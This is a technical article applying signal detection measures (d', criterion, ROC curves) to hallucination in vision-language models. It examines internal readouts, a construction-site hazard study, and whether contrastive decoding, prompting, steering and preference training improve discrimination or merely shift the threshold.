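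In Cacioli's test on 168,000 answers to factual questions, raising the temperature changed both c and discrimination. Temperature divides the scores of all possible next tokens before the model draws one at random, so high values make unlikely tokens more likely. Cacioli had registered the prediction that raising it would shift c and leave discrimination unchanged, which would have made it a convenient way to move a model's threshold. For the base version of Llama-3-8B, going from a temperature of 0.1 to 2.0 moved c from −2.51 to −1.43 and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.86.

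The higher AUROC was not a sign of greater knowledge, because the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. At a high temperature, the model writes different answers, including more bad ones, and the bad ones are easier to tell from the good ones by their probability. In an experiment on people, the stimulus stays the same when the criterion moves, but here changing the temperature also changes the answer being judged.

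Yes/no questions about a fixed image avoid that problem, but their results depend on the sampling temperature. When a model draws its answer at random, its probability of saying "yes" depends on the answer score divided by the temperature, which is equivalent to adding noise to the score. Take model A again, with answer scores that average −1 for absent objects and +3 for present ones and a standard deviation of 2. Sampling at a temperature of 1 lowers its hit rate from 0.93 to about 0.87 and raises its false-alarm rate from 0.31 to about 0.35. Its d' falls from 2.0 to 1.5 and c moves from −0.5 to about −0.4, although the scores have not changed. Two papers that test the same model at different temperatures can therefore disagree about its discrimination and its criterion. Recording the answer scores would resolve the disagreement.

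## Poor discrimination or the wrong threshold: evidence from inside the models

Counts of hits and false alarms come from a model's answers alone. With open-weight models, researchers can also train an internal readout, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the thing in question is present. Readouts often beat the models' own answers, and a common conclusion is that the models see well enough but decide badly. As a case for moving the threshold, the argument runs:

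1. The model's activations separate present cases from absent ones.
2. The answer score keeps that separation.
3. Moving the threshold on the answer score would therefore recover the lost accuracy.

A good readout supports step 1 but does not establish step 2, because information in the activations can be lost before it reaches the answer score. Changing the threshold can't recover that information, since a threshold acts only on the score.

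### Near the excavator or far from it

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested all three steps on one task. The study started with photographs of construction sites that showed an excavator and at least one worker. A program cut one worker out of each photograph, erased every worker from the scene, and pasted the cut-out back to make two images, one with the worker near the excavator and one with the worker farther away on roughly the same strip of ground. Manual screening left 355 pairs of images that differ only in where the worker stands.

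Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, were asked whether the worker was close enough to the excavator's working area to be struck, and had to answer "hazard" or "safe". A "hazard" answer is a hit if the worker is near the working area and a false alarm if the worker is far from it. The answer score is the log-odds of "hazard" over "safe".

The readout was a logistic regression on the activations of one layer, averaged over all positions in the sequence. Both images of a pair always went into the same split of the data, so the readout was never tested on a scene it had been trained on.

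| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Near images called hazardous (H) | 84.5% | 100% |
| Far images called hazardous (F) | 74.1% | 100% |
| AUROC of the answer score | 0.681 | 0.633 |
| AUROC of the internal readout | 0.824 | 0.913 |

For Qwen, z(H) is 1.015 and z(F) is 0.646, which gives a d' of 0.37 and a c of −0.83. Qwen's answers therefore show poor discrimination and a very liberal criterion. InternVL answered "hazard" to everything, so its d' is zero.

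The AUROCs indicate better discrimination than the models' answers do. By the equal-variance formula, Qwen's AUROC of 0.681 corresponds to a d' of √2 × 0.47, or 0.67, nearly twice the value calculated from its answers. InternVL's 0.633 corresponds to a d' of 0.48, although its answers show no discrimination. Such a gap can arise when the score distributions have unequal widths, because d' then depends on the threshold. If Qwen's near scores were about 1.45 times as spread out as its far ones, its liberal threshold would account for the whole difference.

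A second run of Qwen, at a lower image resolution, supports this explanation. At the model's own threshold, H was 0.856 and F was 0.783, which gives a d' of 0.28. The best threshold on the same scores gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate) of 0.648. That accuracy requires a d' of at least 0.76, so moving the threshold alone more than doubled d'.

So step 1 holds for these images. The readouts' AUROCs correspond to a d' of about 1.3 for Qwen and 1.9 for InternVL. Step 2 mostly fails, because the answer scores keep only half of that separation for Qwen and a quarter for InternVL.

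### The offset and the shift

To explain the false alarms, Zhou splits the answer score into parts:

**S = b + Δr + ε**

Here r is 0 for a far image and 1 for a near one. The offset b is the average score of the far images, the relational shift Δ is the average rise in the score when the worker moves close to the machine, and ε is the remainder. If a model's threshold is zero, b must be below zero and b + Δ must be above it.

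| | Offset b | Shift Δ | b/Δ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.4) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.03 | 1.03 | 7.8 (6.5 to 9.6) |

In both models, the average far image scores above the threshold of zero, and moving the worker closer raises the score further. The midpoint between the near and far scores is about 1.0 for Qwen and 8.5 for InternVL, so the threshold is too low for Qwen and far too low for InternVL.

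The offset also differs from scene to scene. When both images in a pair showed the same scene, Qwen gave the near image the higher score 78.6% of the time. Across all pairings of a near and a far image, regardless of scene, the figure was 68.1% (the AUROC). Comparing two images of one scene cancels whatever the scene itself adds to the score. If the remaining noise is normal and equally wide for near and far images, a separate threshold for each scene would give Qwen a balanced accuracy of about 0.71. The corresponding estimate for InternVL, which ranked 73.2% of its same-scene pairs correctly, is 0.67. Such thresholds might be possible for a fixed camera that watches one site for weeks, but not for a stream of unrelated photographs.

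To find the source of the offset, Zhou also showed the models the same 355 scenes without a worker, so the correct answer was always "safe".

| Average score | No worker | Worker far away | Worker near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4.77 | 8.03 | 9.06 |

Without a worker, Qwen answered "hazard" for only 11% of the scenes. Adding a distant worker raised its score by 1.48, which was 2.4 times the increase from then moving that worker next to the excavator. In InternVL the ratio was 3.2, but the model called every scene hazardous, including those without people, so an excavator and a question about being struck were enough to produce that answer.

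Zhou concludes that the models have learned to associate a worker and an excavator with danger, and that this association overrides the worker's position. The control is good evidence that the presence of a worker drives Qwen's score. The ratio of 2.4 is weaker evidence of a fault. Nobody can be struck on an empty site, so a sensible observer would also become much less certain of safety once someone walked into view. Qwen errs when a distant worker moves its score over the threshold.

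Distance itself had little effect. Zhou measured the distance from the worker to the excavator in units of the machine's apparent size. Qwen answered "hazard" for 77.5% of the nearest quarter of the far images and 66.3% of the farthest quarter. Its answers were also inconsistent. It called 74.1% of the far images hazardous, but when asked directly whether a worker was visible, it said yes for only 54.6%. So in at least 19.5% of the far images, it warned of danger to a worker it did not report as visible.

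### Three losses

Balanced accuracy puts these results on one scale. The Qwen figures come from the lower-resolution run, which also supplied the activations for the readout. InternVL's balanced accuracy at its best threshold is estimated from its AUROC, assuming equal variances.

| Balanced accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Best threshold on the answer score | 0.65 | about 0.60 |
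| Internal readout | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Perfect performance | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gaps between the rows are three different losses:

- **Information the model never encoded.** The readout falls short of perfect performance by 0.25 for Qwen and 0.17 for InternVL. These are upper limits, because a better readout might find more, and some images near the boundary may have debatable labels.
- **Information that the model encoded but that is missing from the answer score.** This costs Qwen 0.10 and InternVL about 0.23.
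- **Information in the answer score that a bad threshold wastes.** This costs Qwen 0.11 and InternVL about 0.10.

Only the last of these losses is curable by moving the threshold. InternVL has much the more extreme offset, yet it would gain no more than Qwen from a perfect threshold, because its answer score contains so little of what the readout found. (Zhou also tried to correct the answers by altering the models' activations, with partial success in Qwen and none in InternVL.)

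Zhou calls the false alarms mainly a failure of decision-making. That description covers both the second and third losses, which need different fixes. One argument for it is that in 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms, the readouts detected both the worker and the excavator and correctly placed the worker far away. This is weaker support than it seems, because a readout that is right about three quarters of the time would be right about most false alarms even if its accuracy were unrelated to the model's mistakes.

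### Information that does not reach the answer

Losses between the encoder and the answer are common in other visual tasks. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared multimodal models with their own vision encoders on six tasks that need little outside knowledge. For five of the tasks, the researchers got the encoder's answers by comparing its features, with no training. To match a point in one photograph to one of four candidates in another, for example, they picked the candidate with the most similar features. The sixth task, judging depth, required a small trained component. The full models answered the same items as multiple-choice questions, once with the images and once with blank ones.

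The results below are for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and for a model built around it.

| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points under different light or viewpoint | 0.819 | 0.170 | 0.251 |
| Matching the same part of two objects | 0.536 | 0.225 | 0.298 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 0.411 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Judging which object is closer | 0.887 | 0.653 | 0.597 |
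| Matching art styles | 0.675 | 0.530 | 0.446 |
| Finding the odd object out | 0.598 | 0.315 | 0.311 |

In the first three tasks, the full model did no better with the images than without them. Models with three other encoders also fell well short of those encoders, as did three widely used open models.

These are multiple-choice questions, so a loose threshold for "yes" can't explain the errors. A fixed preference for one letter could, and the models had such preferences, which were much the same with blank images. Fu and colleagues then trained up to ten extra input vectors on 1,000 examples of each task. This should have been enough to cancel such a preference, but accuracy improved only a little. Retraining the language model helped more on most tasks than retraining the encoder or the projector.

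The researchers applied their encoder tests to the image tokens inside the language model and found that the missing information was still usable in most layers, with the sharpest declines in the last one. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) similarly reports that the information needed for segmentation, the task of outlining objects, builds up over the first two thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply. In Zhou's study, too, Qwen's readout was best at layer 21 of 28 and declined after that. Fu and colleagues suggest that the last layers lose visual detail because they have to produce the next word.

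The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full models. Researchers who compare two features have already decided what to compare, while the model has to work that out from the question and find the lettered dots. *DepthLM*, a project on estimating distances in images, identifies two main bottlenecks, one of which is indicating which pixel a question refers to. With both addressed, ordinary training on text answers brought multimodal models up to the accuracy of specialised vision models, without any change to their architecture. So the models could learn to use the information, at least for depth.

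The language model is not always the weakest component either. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) restricted how much the parts of an image representation could draw on one another in three models, and found that the language model largely made up for the damage.

To estimate how many errors have this cause, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. For each wrong answer, they checked whether readouts could recover both the object and its correct attribute from the activations of the image tokens. Those tokens come before the question, so their activations contain information from the image but not from the question. The readouts recovered both the object and the attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

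A readout has false alarms of its own, and may detect a red traffic light that the model never encoded as red. Veikherman and colleagues therefore added noise to the object in each image and measured how often the readout then found nothing. They assume that it would find nothing at least as often if the information were truly missing. If μ is the share of errors in which the model did encode what it needed, then

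**μ ≥ 1 − (share of errors with nothing found) / (the same share after adding noise)**

For LLaVA, the first share is 15.6%, and the published lower limit on μ, 77.5%, implies that the second is about 69%. Qwen's lower limit is 61.0%. Even on these cautious figures, most of the errors involved information that the model had. But a question such as "What colour is the car?" has no threshold to move, so the errors belong with the second loss.

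The image can even shift the answer score in the wrong direction. In *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026), three models judged whether objects had particular attributes. For colours and states, the image on average moved the answer in the right direction but not far enough, and recalibrating the answers cut false alarms about colours by 11 to 17 percentage points. For materials, the image moved the answer in the wrong direction, and false alarms stayed high even for words that the language model had little prior tendency to accept. Changing the threshold can't correct reversed evidence. Yet in Veikherman and colleagues' study, which used photographs from the same collection, materials were easy to read from the image tokens, with an AUROC of 0.94 for Qwen. If the two results apply to the same models, the reversal happens somewhere between the image tokens and the answer.

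The most direct test of step 2 for invented objects comes from *CLOSE*, which turns every object named in a caption into a yes/no question. One analysis sorts the objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions into six groups by the probability the model gives to "yes". The probabilities within a group are similar, which limits how well a threshold on them can separate real objects from invented ones. Across the six groups, the AUROC for this separation ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 using the probability alone, and from 0.60 to 0.90 after adding the model's activations.

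The activations also helped identify invented objects that the model had confidently endorsed. Across eight sets of development data, the combined score placed 68% to 82% of these among the riskiest 35% of objects, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model had endorsed. A stricter threshold on the answer score would catch some of the invented objects, but it would also reject real objects with equally low scores.

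### Looking in the right place

Some researchers look at attention instead of training a readout. Attention weights measure how much each position in the sequence draws on every other position, so they can be mapped onto the image. According to *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), the early layers of multimodal models mostly attend to text, while deeper layers concentrate on a few image regions. These regions often contain the evidence for the correct answer, even when the model answers incorrectly.

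*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a similar result for pictures altered to contradict common knowledge, such as an animal with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the altered details as it produced its answer, but its counts tended to match what it had memorised.

Such maps are weaker evidence than a readout because they show where a model draws information from, and the same place can matter whether the object is present or absent. A model asked about a bicycle should attend to the bicycle rack even if the rack is empty. To establish that the model detects whether the bicycle is there, researchers need to show that its activations change when the bicycle is removed.

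### When there is little to recover

Zhou's edited images may overstate what the models know. In a further test, Qwen judged 140 unedited photographs, each showing a worker and an excavator. People had marked 70 of them as showing a worker breaking the rule against standing within the machine's operating radius. Another set of unedited photographs had 50 scenes with a worker very close to the excavator and 50 with a worker very far away.

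| Images | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.37 | −0.83 |
| Unedited, violations against compliant scenes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.26 | −1.33 |
| Unedited, very near against very far | 0.98 | 0.48 | 2.10 | −1.00 |

On the violations, Qwen's answer score had an AUROC of 0.557, with a standard error of about 0.05, so it is hard to distinguish from chance. The best threshold would raise balanced accuracy only from 0.52 to perhaps 0.54. These results do not support blaming the threshold, even though c is more liberal here than on the edited pairs.

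The readout trained on the edited pairs did no better, with an AUROC of 0.521. Qwen may not encode the relation in ordinary photographs, or the readout may have learned something peculiar to the edited ones, which had a single upright worker and a label based on distance in the picture. A different readout, for whether a scene looks hazardous in general, reached 0.793 on the ordinary photographs. The activations therefore contained information that separated violations from compliant scenes, though perhaps not the worker's position.

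The d' of 2.10 in the last row calls for similar caution. Zhou measured distance in units of the excavator's apparent size, so a very large distance is possible only if the excavator is small in the frame. Qwen may have responded partly to the excavator's apparent size.

Current open models fail at some tasks even on fair, unedited images. In the animal benchmark from *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, a model sees two photographs side by side and has to say whether they show the same individual. The photographs come from catalogues of whale sharks, hyenas, zebras, leopards and belugas, and the benchmark has three versions. In the easy version, photographs of the same animal look alike and those of different animals don't. In the random version, the pairs are chosen without regard to appearance. In the hard version, different animals look as similar as possible and photographs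 of the same animal look as different as possible.

| Model | d', easy | d', random | d', hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.46 | 0.70 | −0.60 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2.06 | 0.68 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.34 | 0.44 | −0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.86 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| MegaDescriptor (zebras only) | 2.06 | 0.73 | −0.97 |

The best of the 18 models had a d' of 0.70 on random pairs, which allows about 64% accuracy with an ideal threshold. On hard pairs, d' was negative for 17 of the models, and the other gave the same answer every time. When d' is negative and the two distributions are equally wide, no threshold gives accuracy above 50%.

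The benchmark's developers attribute the below-chance scores to the models judging identity by resemblance, which is usually a good guide but is misleading on the hard pairs. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models know the answer and report the opposite, and the result from MegaDescriptor supports it. MegaDescriptor is a specialised program that only compares the similarity of two images, and it failed in the same way even though it has no language model that could misreport an answer.

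The developers also interpret the increasingly negative c on harder pairs as a growing bias towards "yes". A fixed threshold explains the change just as well, as it did with POPE's lures. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, moving from easy to hard pairs lowered the hit rate from 0.97 to 0.91 and raised the false-alarm rate from 0.70 to 0.96. If the threshold stayed fixed, evidence for "same" rose more for the different-animal pairs than it fell for the same-animal pairs. This would raise the midpoint between the two distributions and make c more negative, because c measures the threshold's position relative to that midpoint.

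No one trained readouts on these models' activations, so the results can't show whether the models failed to encode the animals' markings or failed to use them. The specialised program's d' of 0.73 on random pairs suggests that the markings are hard to extract. Either way, the answer scores overlap too much for moving the threshold to help much. On POPE's ordinary photographs, by contrast, models reach a d' of 2 or 3, and many of their false alarms result from the threshold's placement.

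### The limits of internal readouts

A failed readout doesn't prove that information is missing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests readouts of 14 vision encoders and compares each readout with 1,000 versions trained on shuffled answers, which show how well it could do by chance. The paper takes results near chance to mean only that this kind of readout, which averages features over the image, recovered little of the information. Fu and colleagues likewise say that the language model might use some other method to extract information that their own tests miss.

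Successful readouts are open to more objections. A readout learns from labelled examples of the exact task, while the model answers without such training. Some of the gap between Zhou's readouts and the models' answers may therefore exist because the readouts learned what the researcher meant by "near". The readouts may also have used the worker's distance from the edge of the frame as a shortcut. The original placement rule put the far worker at the permitted spot farthest from the excavator, which would often be towards the edge. Zhou kept near and far workers at about the same height in the picture, so height can't explain the result, but distance from the edge could. If the readouts used this shortcut, the second loss is smaller than it appears in the table and the first is larger.

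Information that a readout finds may also play no part in the model's answer. Testing this requires changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes. Zhou swapped Qwen's activations between the near and far images of each pair, at the last position before the answer. In the late layers, this reversed the difference between their scores, so the activations there carry the information that the answer depends on. But the swap replaces everything at that position at once, so it doesn't show whether the answer depends on the pattern that the readout uses.

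Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the readout had detected the necessary information, compared with 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the readout detects information the model can use. But about three quarters of the errors that had seemed recoverable remained, and the change made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

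Models may fail to use some of the information that readouts find because of the form it takes. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models did much better with things they could name than with things they couldn't, although readouts found enough information in both cases. Teaching a model made-up names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar problem with judging how steeply a textured surface slants. A readout could recover the slant almost perfectly from the first transformer layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's vision encoder, but the model performed reasonably only after training on the task. Before that training, the information was largely unavailable to the part of the model that writes the answer.

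## Do remedies for hallucination improve discrimination or move the threshold?

A remedy for hallucination can lower a model's false-alarm rate by improving its evidence or just by making it stricter. Anyone with access to the model's answer scores can find out which:

1. Record the unmodified model's answer score on every question.
2. Try every threshold on those scores and plot the hit and false-alarm rates that result. This is the model's ROC curve.
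3. Apply the remedy and plot its two rates on the same graph.

If a remedy moves a model to another point on its original ROC curve, a new threshold would have had the same effect. A point above the curve means a higher hit rate at the same false-alarm rate, which requires better discrimination. Zhou used this test to judge corrections for false alarms on construction sites. Suppose a remedy cuts model A's false-alarm rate from 0.31 to 0.16. If the hit rate falls to 0.84, the remedy has only moved the threshold, but a hit rate of 0.90 would show better discrimination.

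The comparison is fair only if researchers choose the threshold on different questions from those they use for scoring. The unmodified model should also use greedy decoding, which always outputs the most likely word, because random sampling adds noise and makes the baseline easy to beat. When a paper reports only hit and false-alarm rates, comparing d' before and after the remedy is a rough substitute for comparing ROC curves, though a much stricter threshold can inflate d'.

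### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding is a popular remedy that requires no training. It runs the model on the real input and again on a degraded version, then combines the two scores:

**S_c = (1 + α)S − αS_d**

S is the score on the real input, S_d is the score on the degraded input, and α sets the strength of the correction. At the usual setting of α = 1, the corrected score is 2S − S_d. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) degrades the input by adding noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) by adding a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) by keeping only the least informative image tokens.

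The reasoning is that a model with a poor view relies on its expectations, so subtracting the degraded score should remove them. If S is visual evidence plus an expectation, and S_d is the expectation alone, then S_c is twice the evidence plus the expectation. This halves the weight of the expectation relative to the evidence, which would help the scene-driven system from the earlier example.

But suppose the degraded score has the same value, k, for every question. Then S_c is above zero exactly when S is above k/2, so the method only changes the threshold. If the degraded input makes the model answer "No", k is negative and the new threshold is looser.

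Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found something close to this second case. They tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B with greedy decoding on POPE questions about photographs from MSCOCO and from GQA, another image collection. They also tried a deliberately crude rule that only loosens the threshold, forcing the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close.

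| Questions and method | Accuracy | Yes-rate | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO random, greedy | 0.871 | 0.392 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 2.75 | +0.66 |
| MSCOCO random, VCD | 0.886 | 0.464 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 2.46 | +0.19 |
| MSCOCO random, forced "Yes" | 0.896 | 0.442 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 2.67 | +0.35 |
| GQA adversarial, greedy | 0.809 | 0.540 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 0.780 | 0.633 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 1.74 | −0.49 |

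VCD made the model more liberal on both sets. This raised accuracy on the MSCOCO questions, where the model had answered "Yes" too rarely, and lowered it on the GQA questions, where it already answered "Yes" slightly too often. Although VCD is meant to reduce hallucination, it almost quadrupled the false-alarm rate on MSCOCO, and accuracy rose there only because the model missed fewer real objects.

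The forced-"Yes" result also allows a rough estimate of the ROC curve. A straight line through the greedy and forced-"Yes" points on axes of z(F) and z(H), extended to VCD's false-alarm rate, predicts a hit rate of about 0.88. VCD's actual hit rate was 0.85, so it probably did worse than moving the threshold would have.

The degraded images made the model lean towards "No" instead of bringing out hallucinations as intended. Given only the noisy MSCOCO images, the model missed 45% of the objects that were present and falsely reported 1.5% of those that were absent, down from 2.1% with the clear images. Subtracting the scores from the noisy images therefore pushes answers towards "Yes".

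### A single constant does better

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions, half of them about objects present in the image, to see what the correction does inside the model. With greedy decoding, the model answered "Yes" correctly 3,453 times and incorrectly 257 times. Its hit rate was therefore 0.767 and its false-alarm rate 0.057, which give d' = 2.31 and c = +0.42. The positive c means the model was conservative about answering "Yes" on these questions, so a looser threshold should raise its accuracy.

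The researchers took all the "Yes" answers and checked whether each correction pushed the false ones away from "Yes" more than the true ones. The AUROC was 0.52 for VCD, 0.64 for ICD and 0.69 for SID. VCD pushed 96.5% of the false "Yes" answers further towards "Yes". An artificial correction built from a readout of object presence reached 0.89 on the same test, so the test could detect a useful correction.

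The model's activations contained the information needed for a useful correction. By layer 8, a readout could distinguish present objects from absent ones with an AUROC of 0.96. But the degraded runs also kept much of that information, so subtracting them removed some of the evidence along with the expectations.

Bendre and colleagues then replaced each correction with the same constant for every question. They first used the method's average shift, then searched for the best constant.

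| Method | Accuracy | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy with its average shift as a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 85.49% | 0.77 | 0.06 | 2.31 | +0.42 | |
| VCD | 85.04% | 0.83 | 0.13 | 2.08 | +0.08 | 86.48% |
| ICD | 85.04% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 2.32 | +0.49 | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 2.23 | +0.26 | 86.43% |

The best constant, +0.84, gave 86.86% accuracy and beat all three methods. It amounts to accepting "Yes" whenever "Yes" has at least 30% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The accuracy is close to the 87.6% that the equal-variance formula predicts for a neutral threshold. Bendre and colleagues chose the constant using the same 9,000 questions they scored it on, but fitting a single number to that many questions can't inflate accuracy much. The three constants based on average shifts were not tuned for accuracy, and two of them still beat the methods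 they came from.

VCD's shift varied with the model's answer. It averaged more than +3 on "Yes" answers but only +1.23 over all questions, so it must have been slightly negative on "No" answers. VCD therefore strengthened the model's existing answers as well as loosening its threshold. Strengthening an answer doesn't change it under greedy decoding, but it makes that answer more likely when the model samples at random.

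### Gains over a random baseline

Many papers compare contrastive decoding with a baseline that samples its answers. The contrastive methods also include a plausibility constraint, which usually discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the top one. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA gives "Yes" a probability of 8.8% and "No" 91.2%. With ordinary sampling, the model would say an absent object is present about one time in eleven, but the constraint removes "Yes", so the model always answers "No".

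On the adversarial GQA questions, d' was 1.37 with sampling, 1.45 with sampling and the constraint, 1.58 with VCD, and 1.77 with greedy decoding. VCD's advantage over the constraint alone may come from roughly doubling the scores, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Whatever the cause, greedy decoding achieved a higher d' than VCD using the model's original scores.

Less random decoding could explain the whole gain from SIRA, a newer method. *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026) argues that SIRA does more than change the yes-rate, because accuracy rises even where the model already says "Yes" too often. On the adversarial GQA questions, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 79.6% and the yes-rate from 54.1% to 58.3%. A threshold shift alone would be unlikely to produce this result, and d' rose from 1.37 to 1.73. But the baseline figures match Yin and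 colleagues' sampling results for the same model to the decimal, and greedy decoding did slightly better than SIRA.

*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* lists F1 scores from six papers for unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial split. The scores range from 73.5 to 82.1, and five of the six reported improvements are smaller than that spread. The paper also tests nine corrections of its own, six based on visual grounding and three contrastive, and none beat its baseline.

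Greedy decoding also wins in captioning. These are Bendre and colleagues' results on 500 images, as the percentage of mentioned objects that were invented (CHAIR_I):

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 17.3 | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| VCD | 17.4 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| SID | 15.0 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 16.3 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Greedy | 13.9 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

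The researchers then replaced the contrastive correction with random numbers that had a similar average and spread. With LLaVA, replacing VCD's correction lowered the rate of invented objects from 17.4% to 14.1%, and replacing SID's left it at 15.0%. The corrections evidently did nothing useful for these captions that noise could not do. However, there are no figures for object coverage, so some of the differences could come from captions that mention fewer objects.

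Another of their results is weaker. Among the object words that the models wrote, the corrections had raised the scores of invented objects more often than they had lowered them. But raising a word's score makes it more likely to be written, so this sample is biased towards raised scores. Among the ten most likely words at each step, whether written or not, the pattern was mixed. SID on LLaVA mostly raised the scores of real objects and lowered those of invented ones, as intended.

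The internal analysis covers one model from 2023 and one benchmark, so it doesn't rule out better forms of contrastive decoding. *Mask What Matters* (2026) removes the prominent objects from the degraded image instead of adding noise everywhere. In principle this fits the formula better, because it removes the evidence but keeps the scene and the expectations it creates. With LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the method reached an F1 of up to 86.4 on POPE's adversarial split, compared with about 83.6 for Yin and colleagues' forced-"Yes" rule. The baselines may differ, and F1 alone can't separate d' from c, but the result is good enough to justify a full test that measures both.

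### Moving the threshold on purpose

A method that only moves the threshold can still be useful if it moves the threshold in the right direction. Yin and colleagues added the sentence "Answer Yes if possible", which contains no information about any image, to the prompt of LLaVA-v1.5-13B. On the random MSCOCO questions, c fell from +0.68 to +0.26 while d' barely changed, from 2.74 to 2.67, and accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.2%.

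Prompts have a similar effect on refusals in text models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* tested whether 13 models refused safe and unsafe requests. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing (average c of 0.30) than under prompts that stressed answering (0.55). The prompts' effects on d' were smaller and varied from model to model.

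Dong and colleagues moved the criterion of text models by steering, or adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations as it answers. They found the pattern by comparing activations that led to "Yes" with activations that led to "No". They then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, to make the change permanent. On FLIPACT, the test of whether using a tool is wise, Qwen3.5-9B's criterion fell from +1.88 to +0.86, while its sensitivity barely changed (0.75 and 0.73). Its accuracy rose from 65% to 70%, as expected when a conservative model becomes less conservative.

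The change carried over to six other benchmarks. Dong and colleagues could measure the AUROC on five of them, and it stayed within 0.02 of its old value for every model. Most of the shift on FLIPACT was a greater preference for the word "Yes", but some of the shift also appeared on benchmarks without yes/no answers.

Steering in the wrong direction does harm. Steering five models towards action lowered their balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing the direction and strength from 50 labelled examples per benchmark avoided nearly all of these losses. Adding a constant to the answer score worked as well as steering chosen this way in 19 of the 20 cases where it was possible, so anyone who can read the scores has little reason to steer.

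### Training on preferred answers

Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and rewards the better one, here the one with fewer invented objects. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that had received such training. Their published accuracies and yes-rates on POPE's adversarial split convert as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Yes-rate | H | F | d' | c |
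|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.851 | 0.439 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.16 | +0.27 |
| RLAIF-V | 0.817 | 0.346 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 2.32 | +0.74 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 0.848 | 0.423 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 2.18 | +0.35 |
| CSR | 0.851 | 0.437 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.17 | +0.28 |
| HA-DPO | 0.837 | 0.412 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 2.11 | +0.38 |

RLAIF-V fabricates a third as often as the original model, but it also misses many more real objects. Its d' appears to improve by 0.16. To check such gains, Lee added a constant to the original model's answer scores until its yes-rate matched each trained model's, choosing the constant on half of the images and testing it on the other half. The original model then matched RLAIF-V's accuracy to within 0.2 points. RLAIF-V's point is therefore on the original model's ROC curve, and the higher d' is a side effect of the stricter threshold. Across all four trained models and all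 three splits, the adjusted original model's accuracy differed from the trained model's by less than 0.8 points.

The results for captions are more favourable. All four trained models invented fewer objects than the original model, but they also covered fewer real ones. The original had a CHAIR_I of 14.4% and covered 80.5% of the objects in the images. Lee built a comparison curve by raising the original model's score for the token that ends a caption, so that it stopped earlier and named fewer objects.

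| Model | Object coverage | CHAIR_I | CHAIR_I of the original model at about the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 68.4% | 3.4% | 7.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| CSR | 66.0% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| HA-DPO | 76.2% | 12.1% | 10.6% |

Stopping earlier reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement, 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. RLAIF-V's remaining advantage was 4.3 points, well beyond the margin of error, and 5.0 points on a second set of 500 images. CHAIR-DPO also kept a clear advantage on both sets, but HA-DPO did not keep one on either.

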